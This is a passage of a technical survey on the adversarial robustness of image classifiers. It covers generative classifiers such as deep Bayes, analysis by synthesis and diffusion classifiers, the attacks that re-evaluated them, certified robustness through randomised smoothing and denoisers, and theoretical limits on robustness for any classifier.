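*Naive Bayes*, which treats features as independent within each class, is also linear when the features are yes/no. If a word occurs in 10% of legitimate emails and 0.1% of spam, adding it to an email lowers the spam score by log(0.1 × 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.9)) ≈ 4.7. "Good word" attacks on spam filters exploit such weights.

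### Rejecting unlikely inputs

Unlike logistic regression, a generative classifier can check whether an input is plausible for the class it has chosen. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) reject inputs whose likelihood falls below a threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs.

In the two-feature example, a change of 0.55 per feature moves (3, 0.3) to (2.45, −0.25), just across the boundary. The changed input is about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre of the class it lands in, so the detector rejects it. To get an input accepted as the second class, the attacker has to lower the first feature to −0.55, a change of 3.55. With the detector, the attacker therefore needs a change more than six times as large, and the resulting input actually resembles the second class.

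With many features, this protection can disappear. Suppose the input has 782 more features, each with a variance of 1 and the same distribution in both classes. The decision boundary doesn't move. An ordinary input's squared distance from its class centre, measured in standard deviations, now averages 784, and the threshold that rejects 5% of such inputs rises to about 850. An attacked input's squared distance averages 812, so the detector rejects only about 17% of such attacks. An attacker who also moves the other features towards their averages will almost always evade the detector.

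### Deep Bayes and its re-evaluation

Gaussians with a shared covariance are too crude a model for photographs, so Li and colleagues used VAEs to build a family of classifiers, which they call *deep Bayes*, that estimate each class's likelihood from ten random latent codes. All of them classified more than 98% of clean MNIST images correctly. On CIFAR-10, two of the fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly, so the researchers switched to a simpler task, telling airplanes from frogs. They attacked the 1,577 test images that every model in the comparison classified correctly.

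The table shows the accuracy of GBZ, the version that withstood PGD best. The attacks in the table include the momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD that keeps part of its earlier direction at each step.

| Attack on GBZ | MNIST, ε up to 0.3 | Airplanes and frogs, ε up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| Momentum iterative method | 5.0% | 37.6% |
| PGD on a surrogate trained on GBZ's probabilities | 50.6% | 77.3% |
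| PGD on a surrogate trained on GBZ's labels | 66.8% | 79.5% |

The generative versions generally did better than the discriminative ones. Li and colleagues consider gradient masking unlikely, because white-box attacks did more damage than attacks crafted on surrogate models. But the 5.0% accuracy on MNIST is far below the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at the same perturbation budget.

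To classify all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used features from a pretrained VGG16 network instead of pixels as the VAE's input, which brought clean accuracy to about 90%. Tramèr and colleagues retested this model and the MNIST one. They noticed that even very large perturbation budgets had not reduced accuracy to zero in the original tests, a sign that the attacks may have been too weak. Random changes with a few thousand restarts reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to below 50%. This was partly luck, because the model's random codes made it misclassify even an unaltered image in 5% to 10% of runs.

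GBZ scores each class by adding four terms, including how well it can rebuild the image and how well a second decoder can predict the class from the latent code. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the second decoder's term differed much between classes, so GBZ seems to have classified images much as a discriminative network does. A PGD attack on that term alone, using 100 random codes instead of ten, reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

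The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attacks were not designed to evade it. Another attack changed each CIFAR-10 image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. Tramèr and colleagues did not retest the airplane and frog models.

### Analysis by synthesis

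*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces *analysis by synthesis* (ABS), which classifies images with generative models, using a separate VAE for each digit. ABS uses the encoders only in training, because an encoder is a network that an attacker can fool. To classify an image, ABS compares it with the outputs of 8,000 random codes per digit (80,000 in total) and improves the best code for each digit with 50 gradient steps. It then picks the digit whose VAE gives the best match, with a penalty for improbable codes.

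This design limits how fast the answer can change. Moving an image by a Euclidean distance r changes its distance to any other image by at most r. Let d_y be the distance to the nearest image that the correct digit's VAE can produce, and d_c the distance for a rival digit. Ignoring the penalty, the answer cannot change until

r ≥ (d_c − d_y) / 2.

If each VAE could produce only one image, ABS would pick the nearer of two points, making it a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between them. The bound would then be exact for any input on the line segment between the points. For real VAEs, the bound depends on the search finding the nearest image for every rival digit. If the search misses one, the bound is too high.

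Schott and colleagues attacked ABS with and without gradients, and designed an attack that repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best match from a wrong digit's VAE. They report that ABS was the most robust model on MNIST at the time for changes measured by the max norm, the Euclidean norm and the number of altered pixels. Most of the successful adversarial images had started to look like the digit they were mistaken for, as expected from the argument for generative classifiers.

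The result in the max norm is less clear. It depends on a variant of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and on MNIST this rounding alone removes many small changes. Even so, the variant trailed the network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.3 and led only at 0.35. Schott and colleagues criticise that network for doing little better than simple rounding, but the same objection applies to their variant. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks on deep Bayes would work on ABS.

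### Why likelihood depends so little on the class

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can make confident mistakes that no likelihood threshold detects. In their example, almost all inputs of class 0 lie in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and a few lie inside the ball. Class 1 lies mostly in a shell further out and has even fewer inputs inside the ball, so the right answer inside the ball is class 0. The model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell.

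Suppose there are 784 features and the shell is 0.05 thick. The ball then takes up only one part in 4 × 10¹⁶ of the combined volume, so the model gives class 0 almost no probability there. If one in 1,000 class 0 inputs and one in a million class 1 inputs lie inside the ball, the true odds there are 1,000 to 1 for class 0, but the model's odds are about 40 billion to 1 for class 1. The attacker needs to push a class 0 input inwards from the shell by at most 0.05. This raises the input's likelihood, so the detector accepts it. The model's average log-likelihood for class 0 is only about 0.03 below the best possible, so ordinary training would hardly correct the flaw.

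The usual training objective also does little to make a model learn the classes. With ten classes, ignoring the label lowers the log-likelihood by only log 10 ≈ 2.3, while the log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands. Fetaya and colleagues trained *flow models*, which convert an image into a latent code through reversible steps, so they can compute its likelihood exactly. The basic model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a redesigned one reached 84.0% with a slightly worse likelihood.

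A small difference in likelihood between classes is enough for a confident answer. With ten classes, a gap of about 14 in natural-log likelihood (6 in base-10 logarithms, as the paper gives it) produces a probability of 99.999%. Ordinary images differ from one another by far more than that, so an image paired with the wrong label does not stand out as unlikely. The 782 extra features had the same effect in the Gaussian example.

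The *boundary attack* exposed this weakness most clearly. The standard version starts from a random image and moves towards the image under attack, using only the classifier's predictions. Fetaya and colleagues modified it to avoid the detector as well. The detector easily recognises random images, so their version starts from a real image of another class. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the classifier undetected on 100% of images while staying within a Euclidean distance of 33/255 from the original, about a quarter of the usual limit of 0.5. Blends of two photographs had a higher likelihood than the photographs themselves, so the detector did not flag them.

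On MNIST, where blends of two digits are unlikely, the modified attack never succeeded. This reflects a failure of the modified attack, because the unmodified boundary attack had evaded both the classifier and the detector on 36% to 43% of images within a distance of 1.5. Fetaya and colleagues nevertheless call their MNIST models robust.

### Classifying by denoising error

A diffusion model can also serve as a generative classifier if its noise predictions depend on the class. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise n to the input at many noise levels t. For each class y, they have the network predict the noise and compute

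error(y) = average over t and n of w_t ‖n̂(x_t, t, y) − n‖²,

where n̂ is the prediction, x_t the noisy image and w_t a weight for each noise level. The class with the smallest error wins. This approximates Bayes' rule for equally common classes, because −error(y) is, up to a constant, a lower bound on log p(x | y).

If a class contained only one image, μ_y, a perfect network would predict the noise as (x_t − √α_t μ_y)/√(1 − α_t). Since x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) n, the squared error at level t is

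α_t / (1 − α_t) · ‖x − μ_y‖².

The noise no longer affects the decision, and the classifier picks the image nearest to the input. With two such classes, it is again a linear classifier, with its boundary halfway between the two images.

Chen and colleagues calculated the same kind of solution for real data and found that a perfect diffusion classifier has 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, they define "perfect" as having the smallest possible error on both training and test images. Such a model has memorised the test images, so it can match each attacked image to its original. The result shows that images of different classes lie far apart, but not that a diffusion model can learn to classify new images robustly.

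Their trained diffusion classifier had a robust accuracy of only 35.9%. They therefore added a cleaning step before classification, which changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more likely under the diffusion model. They call the combination the *Robust Diffusion Classifier* (RDC). The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. SBGC and JEM are earlier generative classifiers.

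| Classifier | Clean | Max norm, 8/255 | Euclidean, 0.5 | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial training with EDM images | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |

SBGC uses a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models, so its result is a reason not to credit generative classifiers in general with robustness. The last column also calls for caution, because the bending attack did not change the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at all and so probably failed to find a useful direction. RDC's claimed lead of more than 30 points in average robustness depends heavily on this column.

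RDC's lead of 4.8 points in the max norm is more interesting, although the standard error of each figure is about two points. Since then, adversarial training has reached about 74%. Chen and colleagues attacked RDC with AutoAttack, using BPDA to treat the cleaning step as the identity. They could compute exact gradients only for a version with one cleaning step instead of five. Accuracy on that version was 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with BPDA. This suggests BPDA is adequate for one step, but errors in its gradient could grow over five.

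Two further experiments help show whether the robustness is real. When the cleaning step was used with an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy was 71.7% with one random noise level per step, but only 2.3% with an average over all levels. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's output, but it could also make the attack weaker. When the cleaning step was used with the diffusion classifier, the averaged version still gave 73.2%, so randomness in the cleaning step is not the main source of RDC's robust accuracy.

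In the other experiment, they trained a diffusion network with an ordinary classification loss. Its robust accuracy was 0%, which shows that their attacks can defeat such a network and supports their view that RDC's robustness comes from learning to remove noise. But no outside team seems to have published a re-evaluation of RDC like the one that defeated deep Bayes.

### Cost and later work

RDC takes 1.43 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics processor, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. At that rate, classifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about four hours instead of less than two minutes. RDC reaches this speed by using a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once. With the original network, it takes 9.86 seconds per image but has a robust accuracy of 80.1%. Chen and colleagues write that the faster version leaves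 robustness intact, but their figures show a loss of 4.4 points. According to *ADBM* (2024), which presents a competing cleaning defence, RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as that defence.

*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tries to reduce the computation needed by training the diffusion model to turn each input into an easily recognised image that stands for its class. It reports competitive robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, its training includes a classification loss, and Chen and colleagues' network lost all its robustness when trained on such a loss alone, so the reported robustness would need careful testing.

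More recent work uses diffusion models without Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on features taken from an unchanged diffusion model. These classifiers take little compute to train and have some robustness, but both their clean and robust accuracy are below those of the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses adversarial training, which, according to the paper, all competitive models on RobustBench rely on. It adds generated images and trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. The combination improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the finished classifier runs without the diffusion model.

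## What can be proved about robustness?

Better attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of deep Bayes and most of the cleaning defences. A proof doesn't depend on how good the known attacks are. It can show that no change up to a certain size alters a classifier's answer on a particular input, or that no classifier can keep its decision boundary more than a certain distance from the data.

### A vote over noisy copies

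For a linear classifier, the distance formula already gives the guarantee. Deep networks have no such formula, and exact verification methods have scaled poorly to large ones. *Randomised smoothing* needs neither, because it treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input, classifies many noisy copies with an existing classifier f, and returns the class that f predicts most often.

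Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the result can be trusted. If the winning class has a probability of at least p > ½ on noisy copies of x, it also wins for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This distance is the *certified radius*. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases R to 1.16.

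The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to x, so that the noisy copies are now centred on x + δ. All we know about f is that it assigned the winning class to a share p of the copies around x. At any point v, the density of the new copies divided by that of the old ones is exp(δ·v/σ²) times a constant, so it depends only on how far v lies in the direction of δ. The winning class therefore loses most if f assigns it exactly the points on the near side of a plane perpendicular to δ. The worst case is thus a linear classifier, with its boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the change, the winning class keeps a share of

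Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well. The argument uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result.

If f is itself a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius is exact. Noise shifts the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which gives

p = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖₂)), and therefore R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

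The noise level σ cancels out, so R equals the true distance to the boundary. For the classifier from the first section, with 784 weights of ±0.05 and a score of 3, noise with σ = 1 gives p ≈ 98.4% and R ≈ 2.14, the distance found there. Smoothing does not change any of a linear classifier's answers, so it measures the classifier's robustness but does not increase it.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance over which the prediction stays the same. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere after smoothing, yet its certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily close to zero. A small certified radius is therefore no evidence that an adversarial example is nearby.

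### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. For example, if the classifier assigns 9,000 out of 10,000 copies to the winning class, the bound is about 0.89. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.61, compared with 0.64 if p were known to be 0.9.

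Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p = 1. With n copies, the lower bound is at most 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

In the linear example, 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.9, although the true distance is 2.14. More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise.

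Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. An answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies are enough. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains, which it did on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The proof rules out a different answer within the certified radius, but an attacker can still make the procedure abstain there. In the linear example with σ = 1, a change of length 2.1 reduces the winning class's share from 98.4% to about 52%, so a system that uses 100 copies will nearly always abstain.

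### Why a denoiser helps

The vote is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly, which ordinary networks rarely do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier f, so each vote is f(D(x + n)), where n is the noise. The proof holds for any classifier, so it holds for the denoiser and classifier combined.

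Unlike cleaning defences, which have to remove the attacker's changes, this denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. A poor denoiser makes the certified radii smaller, but they remain valid. Even an attacker who knows the denoiser cannot change the winning class within the certified radius.

The Gaussian example used for DiffPure shows one way a denoiser can enlarge the radius. Clean inputs have a coarse feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a fine pattern with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a linear classifier gives both a weight of 1. An input with a coarse feature of 1 and no fine pattern has a score of 1, so its distance to the boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The best denoiser keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of a feature with standard deviation s, which for σ = 0.5 is 80% of the coarse feature and about 4% of the fine pattern. The combined classifier therefore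 has weights of 0.8 and 0.04, which gives the input a score of 0.8 and a radius of about 1.0. The radius grows because the boundary now barely depends on the fine pattern. The designer of a linear classifier could choose those weights directly, but with a deep network it is easier to add a denoiser than to retrain.

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers only to reproduce the clean image and others to preserve the classifier's prediction as well. The second group led to larger certified radii, even though their output images contained strange artefacts. When the researchers couldn't see the classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser using surrogate models.

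*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within that radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 7% without a denoiser, 45% with one trained on surrogates and 56% with one trained on the classifier itself. A network trained on noisy images reached 59%. Adding a denoiser also worked on four commercial image-recognition services, but the test used only 100 photographs. It also used only 100 noisy copies of each, which limits the radius to 0.375 at σ = 0.25.

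### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model has already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one as the denoiser without any further training. They chose the time t at which the model's noise matches that of the smoothing,

(1 − α_t) / α_t = σ²,

so that σ = 0.5, for example, corresponds to α_t = 0.8. They then multiplied the noisy image by √α_t, ran the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image, and classified the result.

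The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at several Euclidean radii. For each radius, the researchers report the best result from several noise levels, so a row doesn't describe a single classifier. The row for the best earlier results combines several methods.

| Method | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 10,000 | 4% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
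| Salman and colleagues, surrogates | 10,000 | 31% | 12% | 4% | – | – |
| Salman and colleagues, known classifier | 10,000 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier results | varies | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues' table shows slightly better earlier results than those of their diffusion method at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, although they write that it beats all earlier methods up to a radius of 2. At 3.0 it is ten points behind the best. Much of its lead at 0.5 comes from a more accurate classifier, which had been trained on additional data. At that radius, the diffusion method kept 86% of its 82.8% clean accuracy, while two earlier methods with a certified accuracy of 57% kept 84% and 87% of theirs.

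The choice of noise level also matters. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 but zero at 1.0, because 0.80 is the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 copies. With σ = 1, the classifier could certify some images at a radius of 3.0, but its clean accuracy was only 60.0%.

On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies per image and a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, certified accuracy was 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0. A smaller network, trained and fine-tuned only on CIFAR-10, reached 63.8% at 0.5, so most of the benefit at that radius did not depend on additional data. The diffusion model and classifier together processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so certifying one image takes about two minutes.

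Training on many noise levels seems to explain why diffusion models outperform earlier denoisers. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images cleaned by a diffusion network trained only on that level, and 72.3% of those cleaned by one trained on the full range.

Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser only once because the usual many-step process adds noise at each step and can introduce details that belong to another class. A single step gives a blurrier picture that is usually more faithful to the original. However, a many-step process that adds no noise did better still, raising a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1. These accuracies are not certified, but they suggest that the added randomness did more harm than the number of steps.

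*DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second round of smoothing after the diffusion model to bring the cleaned versions of an image closer together. It reports higher certified robustness than eight other methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining difference between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation to other tasks that use the features of a pretrained vision model.

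Diffusion classifiers can themselves be certified. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how quickly such a classifier's output can change, then obtained larger certified radii with a version that classifies noisy images. On CIFAR-10, without extra data, they reported certified accuracies of over 80% at a radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5, both higher than those of Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier.

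### What a certificate leaves out

A Euclidean radius gives little protection under the max norm. If an attacker changes each of an image's d features by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so a radius of 0.5 covers every max-norm attack only up to 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers changes of only up to a third of a grey level per feature. Salman and colleagues point out that smoothing with other kinds of noise, using denoisers trained on that noise, can give certificates for other norms.

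The certificate does not cover changes larger than the radius, or new images that resemble no existing input, such as those from the GAN search of Song, Kushman and colleagues.

A certified answer can also be wrong. The diffusion method with σ = 0.25 misclassified 17.2% of clean ImageNet photographs, and it may have certified some of those wrong answers. Certified accuracy excludes them because the test images are labelled, but someone classifying a new photograph sees only a class and a radius. If the answer is correct but the radius includes images of another class, the certificate guarantees that the classifier mislabels those images.

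Randomised smoothing needs no assumptions about the network, but some other proofs do rely on assumptions. *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) derives an upper bound on an attack's chance of success against Gaussian process classifiers, which predict a mean and a variance for each input. The proof assumes that the two closest training examples from opposite classes largely determine the prediction, apart from an error of known size. In tests on ImageNet photographs with this error set to zero, some attacks succeeded more often than the bound allowed.

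### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit for data that come from a smooth generator. They suppose that each image is G(z), where the latent code z consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. In the simplest version, G stretches distances by at most a factor of L:

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖₂.

Any classifier of images also divides the latent codes into classes. Suppose there are two classes, each with probability 1/2. The proof uses the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*: among all sets of codes with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) gains the least probability when extended by a distance η in every direction.

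A half-space with a probability of ½ has its edge at zero, and extending it by η raises its probability to Φ(η). If we extend the codes of the first class by η, they must therefore cover at least Φ(η) of all codes. Half of the codes were already in the first class, so at least Φ(η) − ½ are in the second class and within η of the first. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the share of codes within η of the boundary is at least

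2Φ(η) − 1.

At η = 0.674, Φ(η) is 0.75 and the share is one half, so at least half of the latent codes lie within 0.674 of the boundary. Moving a code by that distance moves its image by at most 0.674L. So for any classifier, at most half of the images can be further than 0.674L from the boundary.

Whether 0.674 is a small change depends on the length of the code, which is typically about √d for d latent dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the length is about 10, so the change is about 7% of it. With 10,000 dimensions, the change is 0.7% of the length. More classes bring the boundary closer. By the same argument, at least half of the codes lie within 0.36 of a boundary if there are ten equally likely classes, and within 0.20 if there are 1,000.

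A two-class classifier reaches the limit if its boundary in latent space is a plane through zero and the generator multiplies all distances by L. For example, if G(z) = Az + d₀, where the columns of A are perpendicular and have length L, a linear classifier is as robust as possible for generated images when its weights point along one of the columns and its boundary passes through d₀. A classifier that divides latent space into a checkerboard of unit cubes is far less robust. With 100 dimensions, at least 63% of codes lie within 0.01 of its boundary, compared with 0.8% for the plane.

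Fawzi and colleagues extend this result in two directions. Their argument so far limits how far an attacker must move an image to reach another generated image, but an attacker can also use images outside the generator's range. Against a perfect version of Defense-GAN, the attacker must move a generated image at least half the distance to the nearest generated image of another class, for the same reason as with ABS.

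The second extension concerns transfer. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of generated images and neither assigns more than 48% of them to one class. Then for at least 79% of images, a single change of length 2L or less alters both classifiers' answers. This could explain transfer even when the classifiers' weights are not similar.

### The limit and measured robustness

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with the robustness of real classifiers on images from GANs with 100 latent dimensions. One GAN was trained on photographs of house numbers and the other on CIFAR-10. The table gives the distance within which at least a quarter of the inputs can be made to change class, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or image. The ranges cover three classifiers for each dataset.

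| Dataset | What the attacker changes | Limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Latent code | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% |
| House numbers | Image, staying within the generator's range | 36% | 3.1–3.3% |
| House numbers | Image, freely | 36% | 0.39–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent code | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image, staying within the generator's range | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image, freely | 10% | 0.02–0.20% |

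In latent space, the classifiers come within a factor of about three to six of the limit. For unrestricted changes to CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the distance from 0.02% to 0.20%, still only a fiftieth of the limit.

Both columns are estimates. The measured distances come from DeepFool, which may miss closer adversarial examples, so the real gap could be larger. The limits for images depend on how far the generator can stretch distances, which the researchers estimated by gradient search from 100 random codes. If the search missed the greatest stretch, the true limits are higher than the table shows.

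### Why imperceptible attacks need not exist

These limits are too large to show that every classifier has imperceptible adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28, so a change of 10% has a length of about 2.8. Tests usually allow changes of length up to 0.5, so the limit doesn't rule out classifiers much more robust than the ones tested. Fawzi and colleagues also acknowledge that a limit on the length of a change doesn't determine whether people would notice it.

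More fundamentally, the theorem is about how many images lie near a boundary, whether or not the classifier is wrong on the other side. It also applies to a perfect classifier, which always gives the true class. Half of the images would lie within 0.674L of that classifier's boundary too, but crossing it would change what the image shows, so the result would not be an adversarial example. If that distance were tiny, tiny changes could alter the true class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people's judgements withstand small changes, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with many latent dimensions.

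Real classes may also be separated by gaps that a single smooth generator cannot reproduce. A conditional generative model can represent such gaps by using a different function G_y for each class y. All codes for the digit 3 then produce 3s, so the argument no longer forces the true classes close together. It can still start from the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier errs on a share e of the codes for one class, the share of codes within η of a mistake is at least

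Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + η).

Half of the codes lie within 2.33 of a mistake when the error rate is 1%, and within 3.72 when it is 0.01%. If there are no mistakes, the limit disappears. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved robustness limits for conditional generative models and calculated them for two image benchmarks. They too found a large gap between these limits and the robustness of the best classifiers at the time, so the known limits do not explain why those classifiers were so easy to fool.
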